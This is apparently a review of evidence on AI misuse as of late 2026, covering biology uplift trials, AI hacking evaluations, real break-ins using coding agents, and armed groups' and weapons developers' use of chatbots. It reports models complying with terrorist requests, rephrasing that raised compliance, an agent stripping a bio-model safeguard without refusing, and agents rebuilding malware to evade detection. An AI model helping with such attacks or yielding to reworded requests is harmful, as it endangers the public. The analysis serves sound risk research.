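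Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group got that far. The researchers also pooled the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

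AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because some movements are easier to show in a video than to describe in text. Over the weeks, people with AI began to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project, as they would in a real attempt. Completing all three core tasks would therefore not prove that someone could make a virus alone.

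### Why the results differ

Someone can pass a written test by giving the right answers, but to complete a laboratory task they have to keep the cells alive or produce the virus. Test questions are also written in precise technical language, whereas a beginner in the laboratory has to work out what to ask the AI and may not notice when its answer is wrong.

The Active Site trial was also too small to reliably detect the effect it was looking for. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but there were only nine successes in all. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but poor evidence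 against a doubling, which would double the expected harm.

Some participants may not have known how to use the models well. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a model can often diagnose a problem from one. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so using AI more does not seem to have been enough. One of the trial's co-authors explains in an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' ability together. They may underestimate what a practised user could do, or what a model could do once people have built better tools around it. A determined attacker might also spend far longer learning to use a model than the four hours of training participants received.

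### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
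|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The sample included only 17 virologists, so their result could also be due to chance.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by attack or by accident (such as a laboratory leak), that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

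The researchers then asked how a more worrying trial result, in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, would change the estimated chance of an outbreak. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated danger, probably because an attacker also needs the intent, the materials and a way to release the pathogen. Even so, if such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, that rise would add $4 billion to the expected harm in that year.

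The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, because most forecasters have underestimated how fast models improve on written tests. However, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory in 2025.

### Do trained people gain more than novices?

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to study because AI's help to experts matters more and will reach a dangerous level first.

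Suppose a beginner has a one in 100,000 chance of making a working weapon and a trained biologist has a one in 100 chance. If AI doubles both chances, it adds a thousand times as much risk for each biologist who tries as for each beginner. Helping beginners would add more risk overall only if more than a thousand times as many of them tried. But AI may not double both chances, because a specialist who already knows how to do the work has little to learn from a model and might gain only speed.

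*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people between novices and specialists may gain the most new ability. Someone with basic university training can ask more precise questions than a novice and is better at spotting bad answers. An expert in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill a gap that would otherwise require a collaborator. Specialists in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

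This is plausible, but laboratory trials have so far concentrated on novices, so there is least direct evidence about experts, the group that may matter most. According to the METR essay, trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research on dangerous questions needs closer oversight.

### Agents that use biological design software

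Specialised biological AI models learn from data such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and can propose new designs. Biosecurity researchers used to treat them separately from chatbots. Chatbots might give novices existing knowledge ("raise the floor"), while biological models might help experts design something more dangerous than anything found in nature ("raise the ceiling").

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, argues that this division is breaking down. A coding agent can run biological software for someone who does not understand it, and can help an expert test many more designs. It can also alter a published biological model or help build a new one. Three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, and agents might make such work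 even faster.

Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in a published biological model. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The researchers judged the resulting danger low because better public models already existed. The agent could also draw on earlier published work, the result on one of the two measures of success was not statistically significant, and an AI engineer is not an ordinary beginner. Still, the experiment gives developers good reason not to rely on a safeguard just because removing it used to take expert labour.

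*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) offers more systematic evidence that tools matter. Agents submitted designs that scored as riskier when they had biological design tools and several rounds to use them. The study did not test a conventional search program with the same tools, so it cannot separate the agent's contribution from the tools' contribution. The scores are also for designs on a computer, which may not work in a living organism.

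The need for data may limit how much AI agents can help. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. If dangerous abilities require similarly expensive data, better programming alone will not create them. Righetti and colleagues think this is likely but uncertain, and a newly published set of pathogen data could remove the obstacle.

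### Newer models

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and the main evidence on later models comes from their developers. Reflection AI ran a small trial before releasing Beam, its open-weight model. It gave twenty people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of all the points that group earned.

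The trial cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because it had no group using only the internet and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The typical score is also a poor guide to the danger, since one successful attacker may be enough. A group of ten is too small to tell whether the score of 56 was a fluke or shows what a talented novice can do.

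Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic scientific training. The Active Site participants had access to Opus 4 without its classifiers, and their results suggest that the protections went further than the model's practical effect on novices required.

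Anthropic has since become concerned about skilled users too. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, places that model above the lower threshold and, "with some uncertainty", below the higher one.

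Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, explains the change. Tests clearly showed that the 2025 models could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but the company writes that it "cannot make that same assurance" about current models. This means that the evidence no longer rules out such help, which is a weaker claim than saying that Claude can replace a weapons expert. The company also describes five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying dual-use research, though it does not assert that they intended harm.

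OpenAI has reached a similar position. Its *GPT-5.6 August update* treats the company's models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which OpenAI expects them to meaningfully help novices make known threats. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* gives a specialised biology model the same rating, which is below the top level, "Critical".

Outsiders can only partly check these judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1 depends on tests that require a lot of human work, and that its newest automated test for expert-level help dates from May. A developer also has commercial reasons to call its model both powerful and safe, so its ratings cannot replace independent trials.

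Such trials are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR essay proposes running two a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. This could work for closed models, since a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but the result would come too late for an open-weight model.

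## How much does AI help attackers break into computer systems?

AI can now do part of the work at every stage of a cyberattack, and the best models of late 2026 can take over a simulated company network by themselves. This kind of test is a better guide to real attacks than a written biology test is to real weapons, because a cyberattack requires no pathogen or laboratory. Spies and criminals have already used AI in successful break-ins, but independent evidence for 2026 does not yet show a clear rise in total harm from cyberattacks.

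### The stages of an attack

A typical attack on an organisation's network has seven stages, which Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI hacking, lists in this order:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
2. Initial access: the attacker gets into a first account or machine.
3. Foothold: the attacker makes sure of keeping that access.
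4. Credential access: the attacker collects passwords or other proofs of identity.
5. Privilege escalation: the attacker gains greater rights, such as an administrator's.
6. Lateral movement: the attacker moves on to other machines in the network.
7. Objective: the attacker achieves the goal, typically control of the whole network.

A chatbot can help attackers prepare, for instance by helping them write malware (malicious software). The later stages of an attack are harder to automate because each step depends on what the attacker has just found inside the network. AI agents can do this work too, since they run a command, read the result and decide what to try next.

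### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

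Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

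The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders and lacks common defensive software. The model is not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

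Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The model also solved Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had solved it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic was not the only company whose models could do this.

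AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate would turn 16 minutes into about 45, and the faster rate would turn it into about 94. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

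Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, reached a similar estimate of 5.7 months per doubling since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The exact rate is still uncertain. AISI fitted its trend to a small number of models, although the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. It also capped how much text a model could process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test cannot show how much further its abilities go.

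AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that July, failed every time.

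*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before.

These runs still differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, so the runs do not show whether the models could avoid being caught. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial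 access than AISI intended, though no passwords. The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI can take over a network from inside than that it can get in from outside. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached "Critical", the company's top risk level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

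Even so, the models fail against many targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 and left 140 unsolved, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

An attacker may not need the hardest skills. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

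### Break-ins by spies and criminals

In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against targets around the world. The company's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes an agent that exploited flaws, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, with human input at only a few key moments. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

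Most attackers whom Anthropic catches use AI less ambitiously. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared what each had done with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used it to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

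The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker was, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The November campaign scored 100, although it used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It scored higher because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another.

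Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56%. The scores measure how worrying a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise does not measure how much more harmful attacks became. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. Attackers also used AI 8.9% more to find accounts inside networks they had already entered and 8.6% less for phishing, which is some separate evidence of a real change.

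Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes individual cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The company warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel ones. The hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more powerful Mythos or Fable.

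In one case, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It used AI at every point in its operations, including AI agents that checked whether security products had recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware if they had. Defenders used to be able to slow a group down by learning to detect its tools, but Anthropic fears that attackers can now replace those tools faster than defenders can respond.

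Other cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

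The cost of computing is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for criminals like these. Another group in Anthropic's report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs against Zero Energy had a median cost of $168, and the lower sum would pay for almost 9,000 attempts at that price. Obtaining an equally capable model without safeguards, which the group would have to do first, is a much bigger obstacle.

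Anthropic also concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but the cases only partly support this. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to steal about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations included two undergraduates, but both studied in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Small teams seem to manage work that once took many specialists, but these cases are poor evidence of what a complete beginner could do.

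### Has the total harm increased?

We cannot estimate from these cases how much harm AI causes overall. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers, so it may miss much of the misuse. But it publishes the most striking cases, which can make the average attacker look more capable than he is.

A harder problem is that nobody can observe what the same attackers would have done without AI. Criminals were scanning the internet for weak systems and extorting their owners before they had AI. If AI lets a gang rob a company in a day instead of a week, that company loses no more than it would have anyway. AI adds harm if the gang uses the time saved to rob someone else, or if it succeeds where it would have failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*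 describes the hacking cases as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. Cheaper attacks can still do a lot of damage, because criminals can attempt more of them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyberattacks and helps them respond, is a more independent source. Its 2026 annual review expects AI to leave attackers' goals much as they are while making them faster and more efficient, as NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) explains. The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is less settled:

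- In September, software makers had been issuing repairs at record rates for months, but Martin reported that there was no comparable rise in attacks yet.
- On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the surge in flaws discovered, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.
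- On 24 November the agency said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability.

The last of these is the best independent sign that attackers have changed their behaviour. But AI-assisted attacks can become more common without any rise in the total number of attacks. For example, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks every year and the share involving AI grows from 10% to 40%, the number of AI-assisted attacks quadruples from 100 to 400.

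If the total did rise, AI would not necessarily be the cause. The NCSC's 2025 review reported that incidents with a serious impact on the British government, people or economy had increased by 50% in a year (Jarnecki, 2025, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*). That was before Mythos Preview or the Astra models existed.

As of early December 2026, there is no clear rise in total incidents or losses that anyone can attribute to AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because victims often keep quiet about attacks, spies may go unnoticed for years, and three months is a short time for a trend to show.

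The damage has not kept pace with the test results, possibly for several reasons. Attackers may need time to build tools around the models, and faster repairs may have closed some of the ways in. Even skilled extortionists still have to find victims who will pay. Another likely reason is that the attackers in Anthropic's cases had weaker models than the ones that solved Zero Energy. That protection is already shrinking, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, performs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three newer test networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

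## How do armed groups and weapons developers use commercial AI?

Armed groups mostly use commercial AI for advice on practical problems, while weapons developers use it for software engineering. Researchers and AI companies have documented both uses in 2026, but nobody has shown that AI enabled either group to obtain a weapon or carry out an attack that it could not have managed otherwise.

### Boko Haram's AI units

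The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. They came from both of its rival factions, one of which is the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), part of the Islamic State's global network. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

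Foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions to a commander or the unit, which asked the AI and sent back an answer. A group organised this way can keep using AI after losing any one member.

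The units used AI before, during and after attacks to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, make explosives more powerful and review what had gone wrong. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had lost 60 of the 200 men it sent on an attack, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

In another case, after trenches around a military base stopped an assault by ISWAP fighters on motorcycles, commanders asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches. As in the biology trials, the fighters needed practice as well as advice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that 18 fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump. A later assault reportedly crossed the trenches.

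Former members may misremember, or credit AI with gains that came from experience or foreign trainers. They may also differ from members who stayed, and outsiders have no chat records to check their stories against. A Nigerian news report of an assault in November 2024 closely matches the motorcycle story, but it confirms only that the attackers crossed the trenches, not that a chatbot helped them.

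Juelich does not claim to have measured how much AI helped the units she studied, or that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She also did not test the latest safeguards. The use she documented dates mainly from 2023 and 2024, according to AFP's report *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* on eNCA, and AI companies say their protections have improved since. The models have also become far more capable, so the same units might now get better advice whenever the protections fail.

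### Weapons software in Yemen, Russia and China

Anthropic has more recent evidence, which is also more direct because the company could examine what users asked Claude to do. Its September 2026 misuse report includes six cases about conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four cases that involved developing weapons, the users already had the hardware and the expertise to work on it, and wanted Claude mainly to help with the software.

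A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and other missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the engineers were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. It has closed the cell's accounts, but the cell still has the simulation tools it built, which run without Claude.

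A small team in Russia, probably freelancers with ties to a regional university, set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that would choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team used Claude to build the core software, which would normally take specialists in fields ranging from computer vision to chip programming. The members said the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, which is well short of a swarm that works in combat.

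In the third project, a defence researcher in China with links to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences developed a suite of about 16 programs for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Claude did the work of a software team through 12 versions, from the physics of radar detection to the user interface. The finished software ranked which of an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts to suppress first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This project came closest to a usable product, but its advice depends on accurate data about the other side's defences. A military institute could presumably have written the software without Claude, though more slowly.

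In all three cases AI replaced skilled labour that is expensive and sometimes scarce. This probably matters most to the Yemeni cell, since a large state can hire more programmers. But the failed test suggests that the cell needed more than software. If AI shortens the time between a failure and the next attempt, it could help a programme even when its first answers are wrong.

Claude also helped some users with office work. Another user in China had it draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and then criticise the proposal as a hostile reviewer would. A user linked to Iran used Claude to compile handbooks on the positions of American warships from public information. Anthropic says it has a limited view of the Yemeni programme, and it cannot know how any of these users would have done without Claude. But models made steady progress on simulated weapons-development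 and targeting tasks in its new tests.

### How often models help with terrorist requests

Juelich and Anthropic describe users who succeeded in getting help, but their accounts don't show how often models give it. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot study of this question by Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet. Testers put single written requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded almost 2,500 answers. They judged an answer's usefulness by comparing it with what a competent person could gather from the web in a similar time. About a third of the answers gave real help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack.

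The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered anyway. Changing the wording around a request, but not its technical content, raised the share that models complied with from 17% to 42%.

The models' responses also varied by subject. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security (how a group avoids discovery), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Help with secrecy can be as dangerous as technical help. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a GovAI technical report, treats better technical skill and lower chances of detection as two separate ways future AI could increase the risk of bombings.

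Two of the 27 models behind the overall figure were altered versions without safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of requests, leaving these two out would lower the share of useful answers from a third to no less than about 28%. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 types of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. With about 92 answers per model, or three or four for each type, it cannot reliably separate models with similar scores. Some differences were large enough to notice, however, and Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

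A single-prompt test cannot show what happens when a user persists after a refusal, as Boko Haram's trained operators did, so Hadley calls every figure a lower bound. The figures are a fair lower bound on what the models will disclose, but not on the harm that follows, because the test also cannot show whether a company would notice the user and close the account, or whether the user could carry out the advice.

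### Cheap tools and small gains

Many terrorism scholars doubt that AI will change terrorism very much. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups are conservative because a failed experiment, such as a new type of bomb that does not explode, wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making less skilled attackers modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because the attackers are stressed, inexperienced or badly organised, and a chatbot cannot fix all of these problems.

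Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, warn that time and money spent on an imagined threat are not available for a real one. In 2009 President Obama said that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States, but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists were discovering how much harm they could do with knives and vehicles.

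Their article appeared in May 2026, two months before Juelich's study, and cites the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not seem to be using generative AI. Juelich's interviews contradict this for Boko Haram, but they fit the rest of the article's argument well, since almost everything her interviewees described improved weapons and tactics the group already had.

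Armed groups' preference for cheap and simple tools is also a weak reason to expect them to make little use of AI, because a chatbot is cheap and simple. Hadley makes this point about open-weight models with their safeguards removed, which he considers close to an ideal terrorist technology, but it also applies to an ordinary chatbot on a laptop. The more important disagreement is about the total effect of the small gains AI provides.

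Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, so even a small improvement in their abilities from AI could lead to many more deaths. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris, which killed 130. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. This comparison overstates AI's potential contribution, because the Paris attackers also had a larger team and an organisation behind them.

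### Do companies neglect conventional violence?

Brobst accuses AI companies of concentrating on the most dangerous threats and neglecting the most probable ones. The two can be compared by expected deaths. If terrorists killed 8,000 people a year with guns and bombs, and AI made their attacks 5% deadlier, it would add 400 deaths a year. AI would add as many expected deaths if it raised the yearly probability of a pandemic that killed a million people by 0.04 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, but if they are close to these, both dangers are too large to ignore.

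The groups most likely to use AI for conventional attacks may also be less interested in catastrophic ones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits and resources, and risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately. Still, some of Juelich's interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, although ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The need for local support also does not restrain a lone attacker or a cult that wants to destroy society.

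Companies guard against conventional violence, but less systematically. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid terrorist use in their terms. But *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) found that none of their main risk frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the protections those dangers require, treats terrorism as a separate risk. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as possible users of mass-casualty weapons. In September Anthropic said it had launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, so at least one company is narrowing the gap.

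Heath and Hadley both want regular testing for terrorist misuse, designed with specialists. Unlike more refusals, more testing would not burden ordinary users. Brobst proposes stronger safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts, but a bomb-disposal team may urgently need such a translation, and machinists design replacement parts every day. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. In another Anthropic case, a buyer for Russian defence customers used Claude to request quotes and look up suppliers, and each task seemed mundane by itself.

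Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter would mostly block legitimate users. If 100 of a million daily engineering requests came from people building illegal weapons, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Many of the legitimate users would rephrase the request or switch to another company. Some would lose a day's work, and a small firm or university laboratory might have nobody else to ask. Armed forces and their suppliers also have lawful reasons to do much of this engineering work.

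Stricter refusals do much less harm to legitimate users when the subject is narrow and has few of them. Few people need instructions for making high explosives, and a company could check the credentials of those who do. The pilot's models still failed to refuse about one in five requests about explosives, so this is an obvious subject for stricter refusals. Software that steers a rocket onto its target is another, although it overlaps with software for civilian drones and spaceflight. A sensible filter would not block explanations of how to jump a motorcycle, so an army has to rely on better defences around its bases to stop attackers who get that kind of help.

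Stricter rules at one company also push determined users towards others. The Chinese researcher was already running a separate model on an internal network, and Boko Haram's units had accounts with several providers. Losing the best model can slow attackers down and make their work worse, so Juelich went too far in telling the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one provider do not make society safer if others neglect theirs. But the benefit of one provider's safeguards shrinks as the alternatives improve, while its refusals still hinder engineers and researchers.

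## What limits a government's own military use of AI?

Suppliers, national rules and international agreements all place some limits on a government's military use of AI, but outsiders can rarely check whether the limits hold because defence ministries classify most of the evidence. The ministries also write many of the rules they must follow. An AI company can close the accounts of a rocket cell or a criminal gang, but an identity check would approve a defence ministry because it is a lawful customer with a known identity and a declared purpose.

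Misuse by a government means use that breaks the law of armed conflict or violates people's rights at home. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Much military use of AI involves neither kind of attack. A weapon that finds and sinks a warship by itself may be lawful, although many people believe that no machine should decide to kill. Banning such weapons would require new law, because enforcing existing law would only address misuse.

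### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it can act on a mistake before anyone has time to correct it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which ran largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A flaw in a drone's software also affects every drone that runs it, whereas a gunner who misreads a situation fires only one gun.

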